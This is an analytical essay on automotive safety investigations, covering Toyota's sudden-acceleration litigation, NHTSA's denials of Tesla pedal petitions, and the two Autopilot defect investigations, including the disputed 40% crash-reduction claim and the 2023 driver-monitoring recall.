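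The other safeguards might not have caught the failure. A watchdog timer is supposed to restart a computer that has stopped working properly, but Toyota's could keep receiving its regular signal after Task X had stopped, because a different part of the software sent it. A separate monitoring chip might detect a problem when the driver pressed or released the brake. But if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, Barr said, the check might not work until they took their foot off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car. In a test on a Camry, the plaintiffs' experts stopped the task by changing a bit in the car's memory, and the engine kept running with the throttle open.

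On October 24, 2013, the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, and soon began negotiating settlements in hundreds of similar cases. Its 2014 criminal settlement with federal prosecutors concerned its statements about floor mats and sticking pedals rather than software.

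The main reply to Barr is that nobody has traced a real crash to task death. His team caused the failure in the test car by altering its memory, whereas Fritz Hager had triggered the Therac-25's fault with keystrokes that an operator had really used. Barr showed that the software could fail dangerously, but not how often a critical bit would change in cars on the road, or that one had changed in Bookout's car. NASA noted that the 2005 Camry's event data recorder saved no data from before a crash, so the jury had no record of how Bookout used the pedals. It had to decide what was more likely than not from the skid marks, her account and the experts' evidence.

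Barr's evidence still weakens the 1989 argument that a runaway engine would need an unlikely combination of faults. One changed bit could leave the throttle open and disable several safeguards without leaving a trace. The brakes would still work, but a driver who pumped them would lose much of the power assistance. Bookout's crash fits this kind of failure better than a typical parking crash does, because her car ran for much longer and left physical evidence that she was trying to stop.

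The verdict also shows how easily each side can use missing evidence to support its preferred explanation. In *Frequency of sudden unintended acceleration incidents and alleged examples*, Anderson objects that prosecutors may treat the absence of a damaged electronic part as a sign that the driver pressed the accelerator. He is right that a temporary software error can occur without damaging anything, but the absence of damage is not evidence that such an error happened.

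NHTSA continued to reject petitions about Toyotas. For one that it decided in May 2015, it sent Toyota 163 complaints the petitioner had collected and asked for repair histories and recorder data. Later that year an electrical engineer, Gopal Raghavan, argued that recorder data from three crashes showed engines speeding up without the driver pressing the accelerator. NHTSA answered that he had misunderstood how Toyota's recorders handled pre-crash data.

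### The first Tesla petition

Teslas keep much more detailed records than the 2005 Camry did. In December 2019, investor Brian Sparks petitioned NHTSA to recall every Model S, X and 3 made since 2013. Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims* reports that he was then betting that Tesla's share price would fall. His motive does not settle whether he was right, and his petition relied on other people's complaints.

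Sparks's petition cited 232 complaints, of which 203 reported crashes. NHTSA (2021) added 14 crashes, for a total of 217, and obtained event recorder data, logs or video for 118 of the 217. It set aside six crashes as unrelated to sudden acceleration. In one, a Tesla using adaptive cruise control had stopped behind another car at a red light and then moved unexpectedly. NHTSA's review of the petition therefore tested whether the cars responded correctly to their pedals and excluded crashes in which automation was driving.

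Of the remaining 211 crashes, 86% had happened in car parks, driveways and similar places. NHTSA found the same pattern in nearly all those for which it had data:

- In 97% of them, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down.
- In 97%, that heavy pressure had begun within two seconds of the impact.
- In 90%, the driver had not braked at all. In the other 10%, braking had started less than a second before impact.

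NHTSA found no case in which the motors had accelerated a car without pressure on the accelerator pedal. It also obtained repair records for 204 of the cars and found only two with relevant faults. One car had lost power because of a motor fault. In the other, the crash had apparently damaged the pedal sensor because the driver was pressing so hard, and the software cut the motor's torque within 0.04 seconds of detecting the fault.

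About 51% of the crashes happened during the driver's first six months with the car. This fits with drivers being unfamiliar with the car, but it may also reflect Tesla's fast-growing sales, which meant that many of its drivers at any time were new. NHTSA did not say what share of all driving those newer owners accounted for.

Sparks also relied on engineer Ronald Belt's work on a Model 3 that hit the wall of its owner's house in May 2019. The driver said she had stopped and was waiting for the garage door to open when the car shot forward. Belt thought a faulty brake-light switch had made the brake pedal act like an accelerator. He had used an event recorder report that appeared to show the car slowing down when its speed was increasing, but the report was wrong because Tesla's software had reversed the sign of the acceleration figures. NHTSA found the same contradiction in reports from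 several other Model 3s, and Tesla confirmed the error and corrected it.

The log showed the accelerator going from 0% to 88% in about a second during a turn at roughly five miles an hour. The driver then released it and braked just before the impact. The car's front camera recorded a brief surge at the same point and showed that the car had never stopped.

Belt had earlier attributed the sudden acceleration to a power supply that he thought the pedal sensors shared with the motor's speed sensor, but Tesla's circuit information showed separate supplies. He had also reconstructed the pedal data from a driver's account of a phone call with a Tesla engineer.

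In January 2021, NHTSA denied the petition. It attributed every crash for which it had data to pedal misapplication and found no evidence that the cars' design made that error more likely.

### The petitions that NHTSA denied in 2026

Two petitions in 2023 challenged different parts of this decision. Costas Lakafossis, a mechanical engineer and accident investigator, accepted that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal but blamed the design of the controls. Teslas slow down when the driver eases off the accelerator, so people often drive with one pedal and seldom need the brake. In a paper he sent to NHTSA, Lakafossis argued that the locks carmakers adopted in the late 1980s had made this kind of accident rare. These locks forced drivers to press the brake before starting the car or choosing a gear.

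NHTSA received Lakafossis's petition on March 21, 2023, and took three years to deny it (NHTSA, 2026). According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026), the agency found very few relevant incidents and said the data showed the cars responding as intended. The low number of incidents is the better argument against the petition. The data on the cars' responses could not refute Lakafossis, because he did not dispute that the cars obeyed the pedals.

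Testing his claim requires knowing whether Tesla drivers press the wrong pedal more often than drivers of similar cars with conventional controls. After the 2021 denial, Sparks had told The Verge that reports of unintended acceleration were particularly common for Teslas. But complaint rates are a poor measure of pedal errors, since NASA had found that publicity increased complaints about Toyotas. NHTSA's 2021 decision did not compare Teslas with other cars. A fair comparison would count confirmed pedal errors in both groups and allow for mileage, drivers' ages and experience with the car.

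Belt filed the other petition, which asked NHTSA to reconsider its 2021 decision. He proposed that sudden demands on the car's 12-volt electrical system had caused some or all of the crashes. According to InsideEVs' *NHTSA Investigating Tesla Unintended Acceleration Once Again*, he placed the flaw in the inverter, which controls the power going to the motor. He argued that an accessory could suddenly draw extra power and that the car's diagnostics would not register the result as a fault.

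NHTSA (2023) opened the case on June 29, 2023, and estimated that it covered 1.8 million cars, a figure that later grew to 2.2 million. It closed the case on December 4, 2026, more than three years after the 120-day deadline. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency considered owners' complaints, information from Tesla and material that Belt had submitted up to mid-2025. The agency saw "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis" with the surges that owners had reported. According to *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (Claims Journal, 2026), NHTSA thought driver error was the likely cause of the incidents cited.

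NHTSA denied a petition asking for a recall because it found nothing to connect Belt's theory with the crashes. It did not conclude that the electrical fault could never happen.

### Can investigators trust the maker's logs?

The obvious objection to the Tesla decisions is that Tesla supplied most of the data. Investigators depended on the company to extract and explain the logs, and it would have faced an expensive recall if NHTSA had found a defect.

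Deliberate falsification seems unlikely in the case that NHTSA described in most detail, that of the Model 3 that hit the house. Sparks provided a partial copy of the event recorder report, and its figures for speed, steering and pedal position matched Tesla's log, allowing for the systems' different sampling rates. The video matched too, though it also came from Tesla. To deceive investigators, Tesla would have had to alter the log and video to agree with a report that Sparks already had.

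An unintentional error is harder to rule out. In these cars, the pedal sensors produce voltages, which a converter in the drive unit turns into numbers. The drive unit then sends the same numbers to the log and the event recorder. If something corrupted the signal before the numbers were sent, both records would show a pressed pedal when the driver's foot was somewhere else, so agreement between them doesn't exclude this kind of error.

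NHTSA based its answer on the car's design. The pedal has two sensors with separate power supplies and different voltage ranges, and a second processor checks both signals and calculates the motor's torque independently. A mismatch cuts the power. A false signal would therefore have to produce two different but consistent voltages, or cause the same error in both processors. This makes the theory that a false signal caused the acceleration much less likely, but in 2021 NHTSA relied on design information, logs and repair records. It did not report testing a car by disturbing its electrical supply, as NASA's engineers had done with Toyotas.

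The brake data are a more independent check. The brakes are hydraulic and separate from the motor controls, and in the Model 3 case NHTSA had a record of brake fluid pressure as well as a signal from the brake switch. A corrupted accelerator reading would not erase either. If drivers had been pressing the brake hard, as many of them said, the logs should have recorded it. To explain those crashes, a 12-volt fault would have to both create a false accelerator signal and hide the braking. It could more easily explain a crash in which the driver had no foot on either pedal and no time to react.

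The clustering of crashes in car parks does not show whether pedal misapplication or an electrical disturbance caused them, since either would lead to some clustering there. Drivers move their feet between pedals most often when parking, but they also turn the steering wheel furthest then, and power steering draws electricity. In most of the Tesla crashes, the driver had turned the wheel by at least 180 degrees.

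The records also contained mistakes. The reversed acceleration figures came from the software Tesla used to turn recorder data into readable reports. Belt had a copy of the report and built a theory on the incorrect figures. In the same crash, the log showed the driver braking at the moment of impact, but the event recorder did not. Tesla said it could not investigate the discrepancy without the original report. NHTSA found no other crash with this mismatch, and the late braking would not have changed its conclusion. Investigators found both problems only because they could compare several measurements of the same event.

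The largest gap in the evidence is the 99 crashes, of the 217 NHTSA considered, for which it had no data. The data were unavailable for 80, and the agency did not obtain them for the other 19. Drivers described these crashes in terms similar to those used for the crashes with data, so pedal misapplication probably explains most of them as well. But a rare electronic fault could have caused some of them, especially if it also interfered with recording. Investigators could narrow this gap by obtaining the raw data before the maker processes them, and by using a camera aimed at the pedals, which would show the driver's foot without relying on the pedal sensors.

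Pedal records have also become important in crashes involving automation, because they can show whether the driver overrode it. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother inside. Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

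## The first Autopilot investigation and its finding that the system worked as designed

The Tesla pedal cases depended on whether the car had followed its driver's inputs. When software controls the steering and speed, a car can follow its programming exactly and still drive into something. This happened to a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, and the crash led to NHTSA's first investigation of Autopilot, PE16-007. The agency closed the investigation in less than seven months, after finding no incident in which the system had failed to perform as designed.

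### The Williston crash

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was heading east in his 2015 Model S on US-27A, a four-lane highway with a wide median and ordinary junctions. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer at 74 miles an hour and went underneath it. The impact tore off the roof and killed him.

Brown was using Autopilot, which combined cruise control that kept its distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the fullest account of the trip, based on data that Tesla downloaded from the car. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with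 a chime. He last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, when he raised the set speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. Neither he nor the car braked.

The car also had automatic emergency braking, which worked whether or not Autopilot was on. It braked only if the camera and the radar both detected the same obstacle. According to NHTSA, the camera's processor classified objects using many pictures of the backs of vehicles, so the side of a trailer did not count as a target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the Tesla. Tesla and other makers accepted limits like these partly to keep their cars from braking unnecessarily.

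### How NHTSA reached its finding

Research sponsored by NHTSA had concluded in 2011 that emergency braking could not respond reliably to crossing traffic. ODI surveyed a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers to find out whether this had changed. None said that its systems, up to the 2016 model year, could brake for a vehicle crossing the car's path. The agency also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most rear-end crashes but did not respond effectively to a dummy car crossing in front of them. NHTSA concluded that braking for the truck was "outside the expected performance capabilities of the system".

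The remaining factor was the driver. Tesla told owners in the manual, on the screen and in a user agreement that they had to stay attentive. NHTSA's reconstruction indicated that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds. ODI also reviewed other Autopilot crashes in which airbags deployed, most of which developed in less than three or four seconds. Many appeared to involve drivers who were distracted, going too fast or confused about whether Autopilot was on. Some happened in city traffic, construction zones or heavy rain. ODI saw no pattern in drivers' confusion that pointed to a design defect.

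NHTSA recognised that a driver's mistake did not rule out a defect, because under the 1975 wheels ruling a maker must allow for foreseeable misuse. It called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", and ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or passed out, and had tested safeguards. In September 2016, after the crash, Tesla also made the warnings come sooner and began disabling Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored them. NHTSA decided that Tesla's measures appeared to have "addressed the unreasonable risk". It identified no defect trend and closed the case with its usual disclaimer.

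### What follows from using the maker's specification

Asking whether a system performed as designed can reveal departures from its specification, but not flaws in the specification itself. The Therac-25, for example, departed from its specification when it gave electron treatment at the far higher beam current meant for X-rays. The question also favours a maker that promises little. Tesla's instructions required the driver to watch the road at all times, so the driver was expected to handle anything Autopilot failed to detect. By that standard, hardly any crash into an undetected obstacle could count as a failure of Autopilot.

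NHTSA reduced this problem for emergency braking by comparing Tesla with its competitors, and its conclusion was reasonable. Emergency braking is a backup for a driver who is already watching the road, and a car that brakes for some hazards is safer than one that brakes for none. If missing a crossing truck were a defect, every maker in the survey would have had to recall its cars. But the comparison cannot reveal a risk that the whole industry accepts.

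The reasoning is weaker for Autopilot, which drove for long stretches and so gave people a reason to stop watching. Whether that created an unreasonable risk depended on what drivers did. NHTSA established that Tesla had considered inattention and built safeguards against it, but this does not show that they worked. A warning system can meet its specification and still fail to keep a driver engaged. Nothing suggests that the warnings malfunctioned on Brown's trip, yet he went nearly six minutes at one point without the car detecting his hands.

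It is also unclear whether the September 2016 update would have saved Brown. Under the new settings, a car travelling at his speed on this kind of road, with nothing ahead of it, gave its first warning after two minutes without hands on the wheel. Brown had adjusted his speed less than two minutes before the impact. If that reset the timer, the warning would have come too late. The new rule that shut off Autosteer after three warnings was more likely to have saved him, because it might have disabled Autopilot earlier in the trip.

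### The NTSB's answer

The NTSB agreed with NHTSA on the main facts. It found that the car's systems were not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. But it named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use Autopilot in ways Tesla had warned against.

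Tesla's manual warned that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, where drivers enter and leave by ramps and nobody crosses. Brown had used Autopilot on a road with no central divider and then on US-27A, where trucks could turn across his path. The car could identify the type of road from satellite positioning and map data, and it used this to cap its speed but not to stop Autopilot from switching on. On US-27A, it would have let Brown set a speed of up to 90 miles an hour.

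The NTSB also used Tesla's specification but drew the opposite conclusion from NHTSA. It reasoned that if a system cannot handle crossing traffic, its maker should prevent it from running where traffic crosses. This is a better use of the specification, because Tesla already had the information it needed to enforce its own instructions.

The NTSB also criticised Autopilot for monitoring drivers by the force they applied to the steering wheel, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without looking at the road. A driver with no hands on the wheel may also still be watching, so the 25 seconds are limited evidence of whether Brown was paying attention. His failure to react to a truck in plain view is stronger evidence that he was not. Investigators could not establish why. They found no sign that he was using his phone or laptops, although damage made the results inconclusive for the phone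 and one laptop.

Board member Christopher Hart added a statement, which Chairman Robert Sumwalt joined, arguing that very few owners read the manual. Hart also thought the name "Autopilot" might make ordinary drivers think they do not need to pay attention. NHTSA had treated the name as outside the scope of its investigation.

The agencies disagreed partly because the NTSB had to explain one death, while NHTSA had to decide whether it had grounds to pursue a recall of 43,781 cars. But NHTSA's standard on foreseeable misuse allowed it to ask whether Autopilot kept drivers engaged, so its mandate does not fully explain why it accepted Tesla's safeguards. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers confine their systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to monitor drivers. NHTSA later examined how Autopilot might undermine drivers' supervision, in the investigation that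 led to the 2023 recall.

### The claim that Autosteer cut crashes by 40 percent

In its closing report, NHTSA wrote that Tesla's crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". That statistic became better known than the report's reasoning. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the figure the same day, and Tesla cited it again in March 2018, after another driver died while using Autopilot.

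ODI had added up the crashes in which airbags deployed and divided them by the miles driven before and after each car received Autosteer:

- **Before:** 86 crashes ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles
- **After:** 192 crashes ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

Even with perfect data, this 39% fall would not show that Autosteer prevented crashes. As NHTSA said in a footnote, the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. Tesla had also enabled automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before it released Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles lacked protections that the later ones had.

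In May 2018, NHTSA said it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency called the figure a "cursory comparison", meant to check whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which could have justified further investigation. That was a fair account of what the comparison could show, but it came more than 15 months after the original claim and did not address a serious problem with the mileage.

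Statistician Randy Whitfield set out that problem in Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. The data instead gave the last reading before installation and the next one after it, and for many cars one or both were missing. Whitfield sorted the cars by what the readings could establish:

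| Installation mileage | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Between two different readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later reading known | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No readings; NHTSA assumed Autosteer came with the car | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

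Another 135 cars had other gaps in their records and hardly affected the totals.

For 14,260 cars, NHTSA counted 15 crashes that happened before Autosteer was installed but none of the miles the cars had driven by then. It did the same with three crashes in cars that supposedly came with Autosteer. Removing these 18 crashes lowers the crash rate before Autosteer to 1.05 per million miles and shrinks the drop in the rate after Autosteer from 39% to 22%.

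The 8,881 cars with two different readings create more uncertainty. NHTSA left out the miles they drove between the readings, about 59 million, which is 2.6 times the miles it counted for them before installation. If all the missing miles came before Autosteer, the overall 39% fall in the crash rate becomes a 17% rise, and if they all came afterwards, the fall grows to 51%. Whitfield found that the gaps were concentrated in cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, so leaving them out probably inflated the earlier rate more than the later one. This made the comparison unreliable even as a simple check for danger, because an inflated earlier rate could hide an increase in crashes.

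Only the 5,714 cars with exact readings have no missing miles. Their rate rose from 0.76 crashes per million miles (32 ÷ 42.0) before Autosteer was installed to 1.21 (64 ÷ 52.8) after, an increase of 59%. But these cars are only 13% of the total, and they were not typical, since all the other cars together had about 0.70 crashes per million miles after installation. The group also excludes any car that an owner scrapped before Autosteer became available, which could make the earlier rate look too low.

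In Whitfield's statistical model, which allowed for mileage, the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer was installed (95% confidence interval 1.57 to 3.8). Oddly, the model also implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash. Whitfield suggested that crashed cars may have covered fewer miles because they were off the road for repairs, but acknowledged that the data might be too inaccurate. The figures therefore refute NHTSA's claim without establishing that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. A better study would have included the same car models without Autopilot, but NHTSA did not ask Tesla for that data.

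### The lawsuit over the data

Nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla could check the calculation at first, because the agency published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Whitfield's company requested the data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in June. NHTSA then refused the request, arguing that disclosure would harm Tesla's competitive position and reveal the agency's internal deliberations. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to rule for either side in September 2018 but was sceptical of both of NHTSA's arguments. She wrote that the investigator seemed to have performed "a straightforward mathematical calculation". NHTSA released the data that November, 641 days after the request.

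ISHN's *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* notes that Whitfield has worked as a consultant for plaintiffs' lawyers. That is a reason to check his analysis, which anyone can do with the released data. Others have also sued NHTSA for records. Salon (2019) counted 12 such lawsuits since 2007, and NHTSA had to produce records in all nine that had finished.

NHTSA had more success in a more recent case, which the Washington Post brought over crash reports for cars with driver assistance. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises a March 2026 ruling that let the agency withhold Tesla's software versions and crash narratives. The judge did not yet allow NHTSA to withhold information about the conditions in which Tesla intended its systems to operate. Without the software versions, outside researchers cannot use these reports to compare crashes before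 and after an update.

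## The second Autopilot investigation and the treatment of driver misuse as a defect

NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017, partly because Tesla had anticipated inattentive drivers and built warnings for them. By 2024 the agency had decided that those warnings were too weak and that this was a defect in the car. It had already written in 2016 that manufacturers should design for foreseeable misuse, so its legal standard had not changed. But this time it asked whether the safeguards worked, and it had many more crashes to study and better data on what drivers had been doing.

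### The Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was traveling southbound on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Near a left-hand exit, it steered into the gore, the paved wedge between the main lanes and the ramp, and hit a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to Huang's failure to respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relying too much on the system. It also lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

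According to 4brad's *NTSB report on Tesla Autopilot Silicon Valley Fatality is out*, Huang received two visual warnings soon after he switched Autopilot on, 19 minutes before the crash. Leading up to the crash, he applied force to the steering wheel fairly regularly until the last six seconds, so he passed the car's check for hands on the wheel for most of that time.

A year later, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a trailer that was crossing the highway, much as Joshua Brown's car had near Williston. The driver did not brake or steer away, and was killed. In *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB again blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for relying too much on automation. It again criticised Tesla for letting Autopilot run on unsuitable roads. This time it also named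 NHTSA as a contributor, because the agency had not developed a way to check whether makers restricted their systems to the right conditions.

The NTSB had asked Tesla for such restrictions in 2017. *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reports that Tesla had still not responded four years later. Tesla did tell the Board that it believed limits on operating conditions did not apply to driver assistance because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." The Board quoted this explanation in a letter to NHTSA (NTSB, 2021).

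After the Mountain View crash, the Board asked NHTSA to evaluate whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk. In June 2020, NHTSA (2020) replied that it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted. It said that these systems required an attentive driver, and that a single test of makers' restrictions might be impractical because the systems varied so much and changed with updates. That variation is a reasonable objection to an industry-wide standard, but a poor reason not to investigate one maker's product, because such an investigation requires evidence about that product only.

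### Crashes into parked emergency vehicles

On August 13, 2021, ODI opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot, PE21-020. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes killed one person and injured 17. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board, which a driver watching the road would probably have seen.

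Tesla sent its cars an update to help them detect emergency lights in the dark. In October 2021, NHTSA asked why the company had not filed a recall with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). But the investigators were also interested in why the drivers had not reacted. They dropped one crash from the list and added six, some of them involving road maintenance trucks. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes what they found in the resulting 16:

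- Where video was available, it indicated that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds.
- On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact.
- Eleven cars had detailed data. None of their drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, yet all 11 cars had registered hands on the wheel.
- Nine of the 11 cars had given no warning about the driver's engagement until the final minute, and four had given none at all since the driver last switched Autopilot on.

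Most of these drivers had satisfied the car's attention check and still failed to respond to a clearly visible hazard. This weakened NHTSA's main reason for accepting Tesla's safeguards in 2017, because earlier or louder warnings do not help if the car registers the driver as engaged. In June 2022, ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. It wrote that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

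### The 956 crashes

The engineering analysis extended well beyond crashes at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. Investigators studied video, event recorder data and logs in depth for the 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the 510 from the following year, they relied mainly on the accounts Tesla had filed under the Standing General Order, and had video and logs for only some.

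ODI set aside 489 crashes. In 165 the other vehicle was at fault, 131 had too little information, and 81 were unrelated or happened when Autopilot was not fully on. Another 75 involved the beta version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance software, and 37 fell into a miscellaneous group. The remaining 467 were of three kinds:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
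| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip on a slippery road and left its lane | 145 | 0 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car left its lane | 111 | 0 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people and provided the strongest evidence of inattention. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck turning across a rural highway, seven years after Brown died in the same kind of crash.

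Accidental cancellations occurred when a driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, which left the cruise control on. The car then kept its speed but not its lane, and a driver who hadn't noticed might not respond. In the detailed review, 43 of 55 such crashes happened less than five seconds after the driver's steering overrode Autopilot.

The slippery-road crashes provide the least evidence about whether drivers were paying attention, since a careful driver can also lose grip on a wet road, and these cars generally left their lanes almost immediately. But they show that Autopilot kept running in conditions where Tesla had advised against using it.

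### From predictable misuse to a defect

In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, the agency described a mismatch between how much Autopilot did and how little it required of the driver. With the evidence from the earlier inquiries, the argument runs as follows:

1. Autopilot could not handle every hazard, so safety depended on a driver who was watching the road and ready to take over.
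2. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB had told NHTSA in 2021 that drivers can become complacent when automation works reliably for long periods.
3. Autopilot encouraged this, because it was easy to switch on and took enough control to make drivers confident in it.
4. Its checks did not reliably catch drivers who had stopped supervising, and some drivers crashed while complying with them.
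5. Tesla could therefore have predicted that some drivers would stop paying attention. That made their inattention foreseeable misuse, so the design was at fault as well as the driver.

NHTSA concluded that the mismatch had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. The fourth step has the best support because it rests on data from the crashed cars, while the third depends more on how Autopilot compared with its competitors.

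### The comparison with other makers

NHTSA had sent information requests to 12 other carmakers and evaluated some of their systems in person. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining permissive automation with weak checks on the driver.

Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the car's course, and Autosteer then switched off, whereas the other systems that ODI tested let the driver steer, paused their lane centring and resumed it without further action. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from touching the wheel, and it helps to explain the accidental cancellations. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it had treated as outside the scope of its first investigation. Other makers generally used more modest words in their systems' names, such as "assist" or "team".

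In 2017, the comparison with other makers' systems had helped Tesla, because no maker's emergency braking could reliably handle crossing traffic. In the second investigation it counted against Tesla, because it showed that keeping the driver more involved was feasible.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tested 14 partial automation systems for safeguards against misuse. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) reports that 11 were rated poor and only one, a Lexus system, was rated acceptable. The poor group included systems from BMW, Ford, Genesis, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Volvo as well as Tesla (Fortune, 2024). The detailed ratings give some support to NHTSA's view of Tesla as an outlier, since Autopilot rated poor in two categories where the systems from Genesis, Mercedes-Benz and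 Volvo rated good (IIHS, 2024). Tesla was therefore an outlier in particular features, but weak safeguards were common across the industry.

Better sensors do not necessarily solve the problem either. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check where they are looking. In 2024, two Fords using it hit stationary cars at highway speed, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how the monitoring fell short. In San Antonio, the driver repeatedly looked at the infotainment system, and the software reset its distraction timer after even a brief glance at the road. In Philadelphia, the software could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

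### The recall and Tesla's disagreement

NHTSA discussed its tentative conclusions with Tesla between October 16 and December 4, 2023. On December 12, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, covering 2,031,220 cars built since October 2012, including every model it sold with Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough "to prevent driver misuse". These controls are the warnings, checks and restrictions meant to keep the driver supervising. Tesla estimated that all the recalled cars had the defect.

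Tesla conceded very little in the wording of the recall. It began its description of the defect by stating that the driver is the operator of the vehicle and responsible for its movement. It attributed the danger to drivers misusing the feature, and gave no cause for the defect. It said it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". When NHTSA closed the case on April 25, 2024, it described its analysis as aligned with Tesla's conclusion. Both agreed that the controls might be insufficient, but Tesla did not accept that Autopilot had encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

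"Misuse" is also a poor description of some of the crashes. The NTSB noted in its 2021 letter that NHTSA had defined misuse as a deliberate choice by someone who understands the system's limits. A driver who nudged the wheel and did not realise that Autosteer had switched off did not make that choice. In its filing, Tesla counts a failure to recognise that the feature is off as misuse, which blames the driver for a confusing design.

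The remedy was an over-the-air update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks for drivers who used it outside controlled-access highways or were approaching traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged would eventually lose access to the feature. Tesla did not confine Autosteer to highways, although the NTSB had wanted it to. NHTSA opened a recall query on the remedy's effectiveness when it closed the investigation.

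### What the crash data can support

The 956 crashes were not a random sample. Tesla generally received automatic notice of a crash only if the airbags or similar devices went off and the car could still transmit. NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record, so many less severe Autopilot crashes are probably missing. The sample also excludes drivers who looked up in time to avoid a collision. Any collection of crashes will include many inattentive drivers, and NHTSA reported no comparable review of crashes without Autopilot, which might have shown whether inattention was more common with it.

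The timing evidence is also weaker than NHTSA's summary suggests. The agency said an attentive driver had adequate time to avoid the impact or reduce its severity in all 211 frontal crashes, but it had measured the time in only 109. In 50 of those, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. An alert driver can still do a lot in four seconds, but in the eight crashes with less than two seconds, braking might only have made the impact less severe.

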